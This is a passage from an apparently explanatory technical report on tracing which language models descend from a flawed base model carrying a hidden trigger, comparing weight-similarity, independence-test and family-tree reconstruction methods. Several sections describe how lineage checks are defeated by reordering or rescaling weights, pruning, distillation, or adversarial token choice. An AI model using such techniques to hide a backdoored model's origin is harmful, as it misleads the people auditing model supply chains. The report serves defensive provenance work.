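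The investigator compares the weights. In arbitrary units, the squared distance is 9.0 from Plover to the March weights, 13.1 from Plover to the April weights, and 4.0 between March and April. If Plover came from March, its distance to April should be about 9.0 + 4.0 = 13.0, close to the measured 13.1. If it came from April, its distance to March should be about 13.1 + 4.0 = 17.1, almost twice the measured 9.0. Plover therefore very probably started from the March weights and did not inherit the trigger from Heron, so accusing its maker on the basis of the dates would have been wrong.

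An adapter called Tern also appeared on 20 May, with an empty revision field. Someone who first loads Tern in July gets the corrected Heron underneath it. A company that copied Heron in May and still loads Tern on that copy is running the flawed weights. Tern's maker can't fix this by changing the adapter's page, because the company has to replace its copy of Heron.

### When two releases tie

Some releases are too similar for a lineage tool to separate. modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, estimates the probability that a model is related to each candidate parent. It reports a tie if two candidates from one family both score at least 0.90 and are within 0.03 of each other. The developers give the example of a fine-tune that matches both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-v0.3. A fine-tune of v0.1 is related to both releases, so both scores can be close to 1.

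Comparing distances, as in the Heron example, might break that tie. It would help much less with v0.2 and v0.3, because Mistral AI describes v0.3 as v0.2 with a larger vocabulary. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared seven configuration settings before and after updates of public models. Of these, only the vocabulary size changed in this update, from 32,000 to 32,768 items, so the input and output matrices, which have a row for each item, grew too. If the other weights are the same in both releases, as Mistral AI's description suggests, comparing them won't distinguish a descendant of v0.2 from one of v0.3.

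The number of rows is a useful clue, and the configuration can help distinguish v0.1 from v0.2. Between those versions, Mistral AI raised the RoPE base, a setting that affects how the model encodes word positions, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. It also removed a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, which had limited how many earlier tokens each layer could use. Fine-tunes usually keep such settings, but their makers can edit them or add vocabulary, so these clues support a conclusion without proving it.

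Often the tie won't matter. If the flaw is in weights that both releases share, the investigator can treat descendants of either as suspects. The investigator needs to break the tie only if one release has the flaw and the other doesn't, for instance because the flaw is in the new vocabulary.

### Records that would settle the question

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models. In CycloneDX, a maker can list a model's ancestors under `pedigree`, with file hashes and a package URL for each. A package URL is a standard identifier that can include the commit hash for Hugging Face models. SPDX 3.0 has a `descendantOf` relationship to link a model to its parent and a `verifiedUsing` property for hashes. If the entry is true, a parent's commit hash or weight-file hash in these fields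 would identify the revision the maker used, but a repository name or a loose version number would not be enough.

A model signature is cryptographic proof that a particular signer released a set of files. It normally covers the hashes of the model's own files. Users can therefore check a signed derivative for later tampering, but the signature doesn't identify its parent unless the signer includes a statement about it. Signatures on the base model are more useful for identifying the revision, because a derivative's maker who kept the original download can use them to show which official release it was.

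Developers can keep such records with ordinary tools. *ASCENT* (2026), a research paper on how language models handle long texts, lists the commit hash of every model it used. For many of them, the project's configuration files also record the size and SHA-256 hash of each weight file. The software recomputes the hashes before loading a model and stops if they don't match.

Few developers seem to go that far. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, report that AI bills of materials do not yet have large-scale adoption or tool support. They also cite earlier work that found these documents hard to produce because the necessary data are missing. A tool that builds one from a model card can't add a commit that nobody wrote down during training. In April and May 2026, they surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Of the publishers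 who answered, 48.8% rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with 25% of the users.

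## Comparing the weights of two models

If the hub's records don't list a parent for a suspect model, an investigator who can download the model can compare its weights with those of the flawed base. This comparison doesn't depend on the model card, which may be blank or false. It tests only for descent, so a suspect that matches the base may or may not have the flaw.

### Why a derivative stays close to its base

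Training from scratch begins with random weights. Two developers who use the same code and text but different starting weights end up with very different final weights, even if their models behave alike. A developer who fine-tunes starts from someone else's trained weights and usually changes them only a little.

To measure this, treat all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, A for one model and B for the other. Their cosine similarity is

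cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖, the length of A, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. If both have the same length, the distance between them is ‖A‖ √(2(1 − cos)).

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between the weights of Llama-2-7B and those of six models that other developers made by training it further. Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on 370 million more tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 0.9986, so its distance from the base is about 5% of the length of the base's weight vector. Unrelated pairs across seven model families averaged 0.034, a distance of about 139%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore moves a model only a small part of the distance between independently trained models.

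Long training reduces the similarity between a derivative's weights and its base model's much more than short training does. CodeLlama-7B, trained on 500 billion further tokens, scored 0.53, and Llemma-7B, a mathematics model trained on even more, scored 0.51. Both scores are still far above the average for unrelated pairs.

A high cosine similarity doesn't show which model came first, because cos(A, B) equals cos(B, A). Two fine-tunes of the same base also resemble each other, so a match with a known derivative may mean that both models came from the same base.

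### Cosine similarity in practice

The standard version of this measure is PCS, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper on the HuRef method. The investigator flattens the corresponding matrices in both models into lists, joins each model's lists in the same order, and computes the cosine similarity between the two results. The investigator then needs to compare this score with scores for unrelated models of the same structure, since some weights look alike in almost any two models.

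The error in the accusation against Solar Open 100B (see the first section) was in this last step. Sionic AI, which made the accusation, explains in its re-examination, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, that LayerNorm weights are mostly positive even after training, so their shared average dominates the cosine. If two unrelated lists both have mean μ and standard deviation s, their cosine is about μ²/(μ² + s²). With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the cosine is about 0.99. Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them removes the effect.

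Published PCS scores can also be too low. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reprints a score of 0.025 for WizardMath-7B against Llama-2-7B from an earlier paper, but Tang and colleagues measured 0.9996 for the same pair. For Llemma the figures are 0.01 and 0.51, and *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also reports 0.51. The low scores may come from a poor match between files, for instance after a developer has added words to the vocabulary. An investigator who gets a score near zero should check that the matrices line up before ruling out descent.

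HuRef has a second score, ICS, for models whose maker has reordered the weights. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), ICS combines matrices into terms that such reordering leaves unchanged. But the score depends on which input tokens the investigator chooses, which a dishonest accuser can exploit. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would make Qwen1.5-7B look like the unrelated Llama-2-7B. After 100 rounds, they had raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

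### Standard deviations layer by layer

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and it has four main weight matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares only how spread out the numbers in these matrices are.

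1. For each layer l and each matrix type M, compute the standard deviation σₗ of all the numbers in the matrix. This gives four curves, each with one point per layer.
2. Rescale each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1: σ̂ₗ = (σₗ − mean) / (standard deviation of the curve).
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve by interpolation.
4. Compute the correlation between the two models' curves for each matrix type, and average the four results.

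The method reduces billions of weights to a few hundred numbers, and it can compare models with different structures. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct has nearly the same curves as the Llama model NVIDIA fine-tuned it from. The curves also stayed similar when Qwen's developers turned the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many parallel feed-forward blocks for each token.

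The method's weakness is that models can score high even when neither descends from the other. Most correlations among the twelve models in the study lay between 0.3 and 0.7, probably in part because the curves are short and fairly smooth. Within the Qwen family they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, although developers normally train the different sizes of a model separately. A shared training recipe may therefore produce scores almost as high as descent does. Yoon and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion weights.

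### Singular values

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Staats and colleagues indicating that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values and barely changes those with large ones. If training adds ΔM to any matrix M, each singular value changes by at most the largest singular value of ΔM.

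These values are useful when someone has rewritten the weights without changing what the model does. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. A developer can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C, and W_K by the transposed inverse of C, and the two changes cancel:

(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

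(Some models' position encodings restrict the choice of C.) Each matrix is now different, but their product is the same. Reordering the model's internal coordinates reorders the rows and columns of the product but leaves its singular values unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, takes the singular values of this product and of the corresponding value–output product in every layer. It keeps the largest ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between each layer of one model and each layer of the other. It then finds the best in-order pairing of layers. Layers can be skipped at a penalty, so the models can differ in depth. Finally, GhostSpec converts the average difference between paired layers into a score between 0 and 1.

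GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs of models. F1 accounts for both missed derivatives and false matches. This result is a best case, because the researchers chose the cutoff that maximised F1 on the same pairs. Llemma had a similarity score of 0.95 against Llama-2-7B, and the heavily pruned Sheared-Llama-1.3B scored 0.89. Among unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.00 but OPT-6.7B scored 0.50.

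SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses only the first eight layers. It takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, scales each set to length 1, and adds up the absolute differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as a match. Quantized copies of Llama-2-7B were 0.02 from the original, Llemma was 12.7 away, and the nearest of ten unrelated models was 34.5 away. One pruned version of Sheared-Llama-1.3B barely matched, at 23.3.

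On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF was right for 99.6% of pairs. The researchers chose the cutoff partly because it gave the highest accuracy on this benchmark, but accuracy stayed above 99% for any cutoff from 22 to 26. The main failures involved dot-v2.7, a merge with only a small share of TinyLlama. Such misses matter in a flaw search because a small share of flawed weights may still be harmful.

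### A test that gives a p-value

None of these scores has a known false positive rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does. Its null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random weights, and its p-value is the probability that two such models would match at least as closely as the pair being tested.

The test relies on the hidden units of a feed-forward block having no natural order. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's output. The random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike, so if the units had started in another order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Every order of the finished model's units was therefore equally likely.

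If a second model is independent of the first, it contains no information about the order of the first model's units, so the actual order should match it no better than a random shuffle does. An investigator can shuffle the first model's units 99 times and measure its similarity to the second model each time. For independent models, the chance that the actual order gives a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles is exactly 1 in 100. A fine-tune inherits its parent's order, so the actual order gives a much higher similarity than any of the shuffles.

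Getting very small p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues use a faster version of the test for models with the same structure.

1. In one layer, compute the cosine between the incoming weights of every hidden unit in model A and every hidden unit in model B.
2. Find the one-to-one matching of units with the highest total similarity.
3. Let dᵢ be the difference between unit i's position in A and its partner's position in B. With h units, compute the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)). It is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position.
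4. Convert r to a p-value by comparing t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) with the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
5. Combine the p-values p₁ to p_L from all L layers by comparing −2Σ ln pₗ with the chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

A layer with five units has 120 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so a chance match is far less likely.

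The researchers ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B structure. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. This held even for Llama-2-7B and Llemma, which are separated by 750 billion tokens of further training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, to Llama-2-70B.

Such tiny values are useful in a large search. With a cutoff of 0.01, a scan of 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 1,000 false matches, but a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would still identify all 69 related pairs and give almost no false matches.

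A shared training set doesn't cause false matches either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same structure on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four checkpoints, the fast test's p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, as expected for independent models. In the Heron example, the test would correctly show that Finch doesn't descend from Heron, although both learned the same flaw from the same pages.

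The fast test requires two models with the same structure, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. A more robust variant relies on the two input matrices, called gate and up, that many feed-forward blocks have. A shuffle has to reorder both matrices in the same way, so the variant matches the two models' hidden units once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree.

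This variant has no mathematical guarantee, but over 141 independent pairs its output was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be. It can also compare individual layers, and the researchers used it to identify the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama-3.2-3B.

### Running both models on the same text

Some methods compare what happens inside two models as they process the same prompts. These methods require the full weights and enough computing power to run both models, so they are better suited to checking a short list of suspected derivatives than to scanning a whole model hub.

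REEF records each model's internal activations on about 200 prompts. It then uses a measure called CKA to check whether prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. AttnDiff gives both models pairs of prompts with conflicting meanings and compares how the models' attention patterns change. Both methods still work when the weights have been reordered, because neither requires the coordinates of the two models to correspond.

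However, their scores for unrelated models are often high. Tang and colleagues found that the usual CKA formula gives 0.976 for two sets of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. A corrected formula gives 0.001. REEF's developers treat scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, but even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models trained on similar text apparently represent it in similar ways.

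Many of the reassuring results for REEF use Llama-2-7B as the reference model. Wang and colleagues report scores of 0.25 and 0.27 for two unrelated models compared with Llama-2-7B, but 0.75 and 0.83 for two unrelated models compared with Mistral-7B, whose real derivatives scored only 0.85 to 0.89. Scores also depend on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and got about 0.2 with one set of prompts and 0.6 to 0.7 with another.

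Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, tracks how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. Let hₗ be the model's internal state at the last token after layer l, with h₀ the state before the first layer. For each layer and prompt, TrFP records

- the relative size of the next step, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the change in that size since the previous layer, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

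The method standardises these numbers and averages the cosine similarity between the two models' values over 200 prompts and all aligned layers. With a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's own developers and covers only seven model families.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each model to a single refusal vector, a direction in its activations associated with refusing harmful requests, and proposes it as a test for both ancestry and tampering with safety training. In a flaw search, the vector is a poor sole test of descent because a derivative may no longer match its parent if someone has removed its safety training. It could be useful as a second test, to identify known derivatives whose refusals have changed.

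### What breaks each signal

Tang and colleagues also ran five older methods on the same models. The table compares the scores of TrFP and four of these methods on a model with heavy further training (Llemma-7B), a pruned model (Sheared-Llama-1.3B), a GPTQ copy of OLMo-2-7B, and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights reordered. Scores should be high in the first four columns and low in the last.

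| Method | Heavy training | Pruning | GPTQ copy | Reordered weights | Unrelated pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.51 | 0.02 | Cannot compare | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| ICS | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| AttnDiff | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A score is meaningful only when compared with the method's score for unrelated pairs, shown in the last column. PCS gives Llemma 0.51, far above its 0.03 for unrelated pairs. REEF gives the pruned model 0.57, which is below its average for unrelated pairs. Tang and colleagues report that AttnDiff wrongly matched 71% of unrelated pairs at a cutoff of 0.5. Its related pairs averaged 0.99, so a higher cutoff would probably remove many of those errors.

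**Pruning** that removes rows, columns or layers leaves the remaining weights misaligned with the original model's, so PCS and the fast independence test fail. GhostSpec and the robust independence test can still find the link. Deleting individual weights disrupts the comparison less. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PCS was still 0.78 after researchers had removed 70% of Llama-2-7B's weights and retrained the rest.

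**Added layers** cause a similar problem. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, expanded from a 32-layer model, so its layer 20 may not correspond to layer 20 of the parent. Methods that align layers by similarity are more likely to detect the relationship. GhostSpec gave a score of 0.98 for an 11-billion-weight model enlarged from Mistral-7B.

**Low-precision formats** mostly make the weights harder to read. GPTQ packs several four-bit numbers into one stored value, and a tool has to unpack them before it can compare them with ordinary weights. Once the tool has converted the numbers back, rounding makes little difference to the comparison.

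**Reordered or rescaled weights** rarely occur by accident, but a developer can easily produce them on purpose. Reordering defeats PCS and the fast independence test, though it can't change the standard deviation of a whole matrix. Rescaling can distort the standard-deviation curves if the developer multiplies W_Q by a different constant in each layer and divides W_K by the same constant. This leaves the singular values of their product unchanged.

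**Distillation** leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights, as the first section explained. SELF measures a distance of only 4.8 between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, well below its cutoff of 24 for related models, but it can't link the distilled model to its teacher, R1.

An adapter alone is also unsuitable for these tests, because its file doesn't contain the base's weights. Merging the adapter into the suspected base first doesn't show where the adapter came from, since the result would resemble that base whether or not the adapter's maker had used that base.

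### modelDNA: a scan without a full download

Comparing the full weights of thousands of suspected derivatives would take too long. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, in about two minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

modelDNA can read part of a model's weights without downloading the whole file because a safetensors file starts with an index of its contents, and the hub lets a program request any part of a file. For each large matrix, modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, or about 524,000 in total. It computes the blocks' positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For unrelated numbers with mean zero, the cosine between two samples of this size typically differs from zero by only about 1/√524,000, or 0.0014, so the sample is big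 enough to tell a close derivative from an unrelated model.

The tool compares four signals:

- the layer-by-layer standard deviations
- small vectors such as LayerNorm weights and biases
- the cosine between the sampled weights
- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in every fourth layer

A logistic formula turns the four averages into a probability that the models are related. If a signal is missing, for example because the shapes differ, the tool uses the average for unrelated models instead. At 0.90 or above, it reports a match, which it classifies as an exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, more distant descendant or probable merge. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports a family resemblance that it can't resolve. The remaining verdicts are "no match" and "insufficient". A separate function uses the same samples to estimate a merge's proportions.

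The tool's reference collection holds 37 base models, and users can also compare any two models directly. Someone investigating one flawed base model would use the direct comparison.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their origins. They scored 13 against eight possible parents and set aside two difficult cases, SOLAR-10.7B and a GPTQ copy. The tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13, with probabilities of at least 0.94. The highest score among the 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66, which falls in the unresolved range, although the paper describes that range as empty in this test.

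These results are good, but the benchmark is very small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, zero errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 2.8%. At that rate, a scan of 100,000 unrelated models would return about 2,800 false matches. The uncertainty is larger than this because the comparisons aren't independent: the same few models recur in many of them. By the same calculation, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 21%. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probability formula to artificial models and advise users to trust the rankings and verdicts more than the exact probabilities.

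The two excluded cases show that a negative result doesn't rule out derivation. For SOLAR-10.7B, a true derivative, the tool returned "no match" and reported the difference in layers. For the GPTQ copy, it gave no verdict but still ranked the correct parent first. It reads GGUF, another common format for quantized models, much better. A four-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can't read models that exist only in the older PyTorch `.bin` format.

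The tool identifies a model's parent more reliably than the kind of derivative it is. It labeled Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. Someone searching for a flaw should therefore not dismiss a model because the tool labels it a copy or a fine-tune. Unresolved scores are also worth following up in a private search.

### The Pangu Pro dispute

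The best-known public test of this kind of evidence came in 2025. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. They argued that Huawei had built the 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

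The accusers' main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' standard-deviation curves. The correlation was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. The feed-forward blocks also had similar curves. Zhang (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named the Qwen team.

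Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, which would explain the copyright notice even if no weights were copied. The Decoder reported that the analysis had since disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

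The 0.927 figure is well above the 0.3 to 0.7 that the paper gives as typical for pairs of models. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and a comparison of twelve models can't show how often unrelated ones would exceed 0.927 by chance, so a similar training recipe could explain the result. The paper also doesn't establish that the curves would persist through as much training as Huawei reported, 13 trillion tokens. It presents Pangu as evidence that they do, but this assumes the disputed link.

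Wang and colleagues later checked the models with GhostSpec, which measures something different. Of the models they compared, Pangu was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tune of it, and had negligible similarity to unrelated models such as Llama-2-13B. This makes a link more likely, but Wang and colleagues say that confirming it would take further evidence. The robust independence test would be a good next step, since a shared recipe shouldn't affect it. Huawei's full training records could settle the question, as Upstage's did for Solar Open.

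An investigator tracing a flaw in Qwen2.5-14B would already have enough evidence to test Pangu for the flaw and to write to Huawei privately, but not enough to list Pangu publicly as a derivative.

Bin Adil and Aamir mention two earlier cases in which outsiders examined a model's claimed origins. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the developers of Llama3-V had copied much of it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September 2024, the developer of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Volunteers then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. Both checks depended on someone with the right skills deciding to spend time on them.

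## Reconstructing family trees from a collection of weights

The comparisons in the previous section can show that two models are related, but usually not which one is the parent, or whether they are siblings.

Knowing which model descends from which hardly matters if the flaw is in the model at the top of the family, since every other member may have inherited it. It matters much more if the flawed base is itself a fine-tune. Suppose a company fine-tunes Heron into a model called Bittern, and Bittern's training data introduce a hidden trigger. Models made from Bittern may have inherited the trigger, but Heron and its other fine-tunes can't have, however similar their weights are to Bittern's. As Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, a parent's vulnerability spreads to its child but not the other way round.

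Language models often descend from the root of their family through intermediate models. In records of more than 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models were one step below the root, but only 55% of language models were.

### Distances, direction and a spanning tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents MoTHer, a method for reconstructing whole model families from weights alone. MoTHer takes a collection of models and returns a tree in which every model except the root has one parent.

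1. Split the collection into families by clustering the models on the distances between their weights. The user has to supply the number of families.
2. Within each family, measure the distance between every two models. For full fine-tunes, this is the Euclidean distance between corresponding weight matrices, averaged over the layers. For models made with LoRA, it is the highest rank of the difference between corresponding matrices, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix by at most rank 16, while two siblings made with such adapters can differ by up to rank 32.
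3. Compute each model's kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie far from the average. For a layer with weights w and mean μ, it is E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])², where E means the average over the layer. Add up the results for all layers.
4. Give every possible parent–child link a cost. The cost is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty λ if the kurtosis suggests that the link points the wrong way. The researchers set λ to 0.3 times the average distance.
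5. Find the tree with the lowest total cost, using a standard procedure called the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm.

The third step works because kurtosis changes fairly steadily during training. The researchers found that it rises while a model learns from general data and falls while it specialises in a task. Of two models related by ordinary fine-tuning, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. If the child was instead trained further on general data, the parent is probably the one with the lower kurtosis, so the user has to say which kind of training each model had.

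### An example with four models

Suppose an investigator has four related models with no lineage records. Bittern and Stork are actually fine-tunes of Heron, and Crane is a fine-tune of Bittern. The measurements below are invented.

| | Heron | Bittern | Stork | Crane | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | – | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Bittern | 3.0 | – | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Stork | 4.0 | 5.0 | – | 5.4 | 8.5 |
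| Crane | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | – | 7.9 |

The six distances average 3.83, so λ is about 1.15. Each link's adjusted distance is its original distance, plus λ if the supposed parent has the lower kurtosis.

| Possible parent | To Heron | To Bittern | To Stork | To Crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | – | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Bittern | 4.15 | – | 6.15 | 2.00 |
| Stork | 5.15 | 5.00 | – | 5.40 |
| Crane | 4.75 | 3.15 | 6.55 | – |

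The algorithm first picks the link with the lowest value in each column. This makes Heron the parent of Bittern and Stork, and Bittern the parent of Crane. It also makes Bittern the parent of Heron, so Heron and Bittern are each other's parent. The algorithm drops whichever of those two links has the higher value, which is the one from Bittern to Heron. Heron then has no parent, so it is the root. The result is the true tree, with a total of 9.0. Without the penalty, the same three links would total 9.0 whichever model was the root, so the distances alone can't identify it.

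The result depends on small differences in kurtosis. If Crane's were 8.3 instead of 7.9, the lowest-scoring tree would run from Heron to Crane to Bittern, with a score of 9.6. An investigator tracing Bittern's trigger would then assume Crane was Bittern's parent and might never test Crane.

### How well MoTHer worked

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen built more than 500 models to test the method, nearly all of them vision transformers, which process images. Four sets had 105 models each, split into five families with the same architecture but unrelated roots. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right.

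MoTHer recovered every link among LoRA models with varying ranks, 96% of links when all the ranks were the same, and 94% among full fine-tunes. For a set that mixed the two kinds of training, the paper reports 83% in one place and 90% in another. Accuracy was 79% in a larger tree of 121 models over five generations. Among five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got one link wrong, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

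Those tests show that weights can reveal a family's structure, but they include no language models. When others later applied MoTHer to public language models, it did much worse.

### Clues from the hub

The Model Atlas paper by Horwitz and colleagues (a different team with two of the same members) also uses information that is available on a hub but not in a bare collection of weights. Its method is meant for undocumented models, which are the majority.

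Upload time is the most useful clue to which of two related models is the parent. In more than 400,000 recorded parent–child pairs, the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of cases. Of the quantized copies, 99.41% had no recorded children, presumably because developers prefer to build on the full-precision original.

1. Sort the models by upload time and measure the distances between their weights. To save time, use only 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model.
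2. If several models have identical weights, keep one as a possible parent and treat the rest as childless. Treat quantized copies as childless too.
3. If a merge's record names its parents, accept them.
4. For every other model, find the five models with the closest weights and choose a parent from among them.

The last step has to distinguish two patterns. In a "snake", a developer saves a series of models during one training run, and each descends from the one before. In a "fan", a developer trains several siblings from one parent with slightly different settings, and the siblings may be closer to each other than to the parent. Models in a snake that are close in weights also tend to be close in time. If distance in weights correlates strongly with distance in time, the method chooses the nearest neighbour as the parent. Otherwise, it chooses the oldest of the neighbours, which is more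 likely to be the parent of the fan.

The researchers tested this on three public model families. The majority baseline in the table predicts that every model is a child of the model with the most children.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas method | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Majority | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
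| Random links | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Much of the gain comes from the simple rule about quantized copies. Without it, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.6%. Dropping the rule about upload times lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points in any family.

The quantization rule is also fairly safe in a flaw search. If someone did fine-tune a quantized copy, the method will probably attach the fine-tuned model to the full-precision original. The model is still on the right branch, so the mistake matters only if the flaw arose during quantization.

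The accuracy figures may be too high for undocumented models. The correct answers came from the hub's `base_model` records, so every test model had a recorded relative. The researchers kept at most three childless models per parent to limit the downloads, and they gave the method the known parents of merges. Even at 80% accuracy, one link in five is wrong, and a wrong link near the top of a tree can put a whole branch in the wrong place.

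### Using a third model to find the direction

*Witness Overlap*, published by Li, Zeng and colleagues in September 2026, uses weights to decide which of two models is the parent, without relying on upload times or kurtosis. The test uses a third member of the family as a "witness".

Separate fine-tunes of one parent usually change its weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. From one child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction, so the cosine is higher. The test computes the cosine at both models in the pair and predicts that the model with the lower value is the parent.

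If d is the distance between two models' weights, the cosine at model A between the directions to B and to the witness W is

(d(A,B)² + d(A,W)² − d(B,W)²) / (2 · d(A,B) · d(A,W))

For Bittern and Crane in the example, with Stork as the witness, this gives about 0 at Bittern and 0.38 at Crane. Bittern is correctly identified as the parent, even if the kurtosis points the other way. (The published test averages the cosine over many weight matrices instead of computing it once.)

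Li and colleagues tried the method on 176 language models in 16 families, using a single witness for each decision about which model is the parent. A second version compares only the 16 main directions of change in each matrix. They also ran MoTHer and a rule from *Neural Phylogeny*, an earlier paper on detecting parents and children. That rule takes the model with the smaller weights overall as the parent.

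| Method | Direction correct | Root correct |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 95.3% | 15 of 16 |
| Witness Overlap, main directions | 93.5% | 16 of 16 |
| Model closest to all the others | – | 13 of 16 |
| *Neural Phylogeny*, size rule | 76.9% | 3 of 16 |
| MoTHer | 74.4% | 3 of 16 |

Kurtosis is only a weak clue to direction for language models, since guessing would get half of the directions right. Averaging over all available witnesses raised Witness Overlap's accuracy on direction to 99–100%. The test is most likely to fail when the child's training changed the weights much less than the witness's did, or when both changed them in similar ways.

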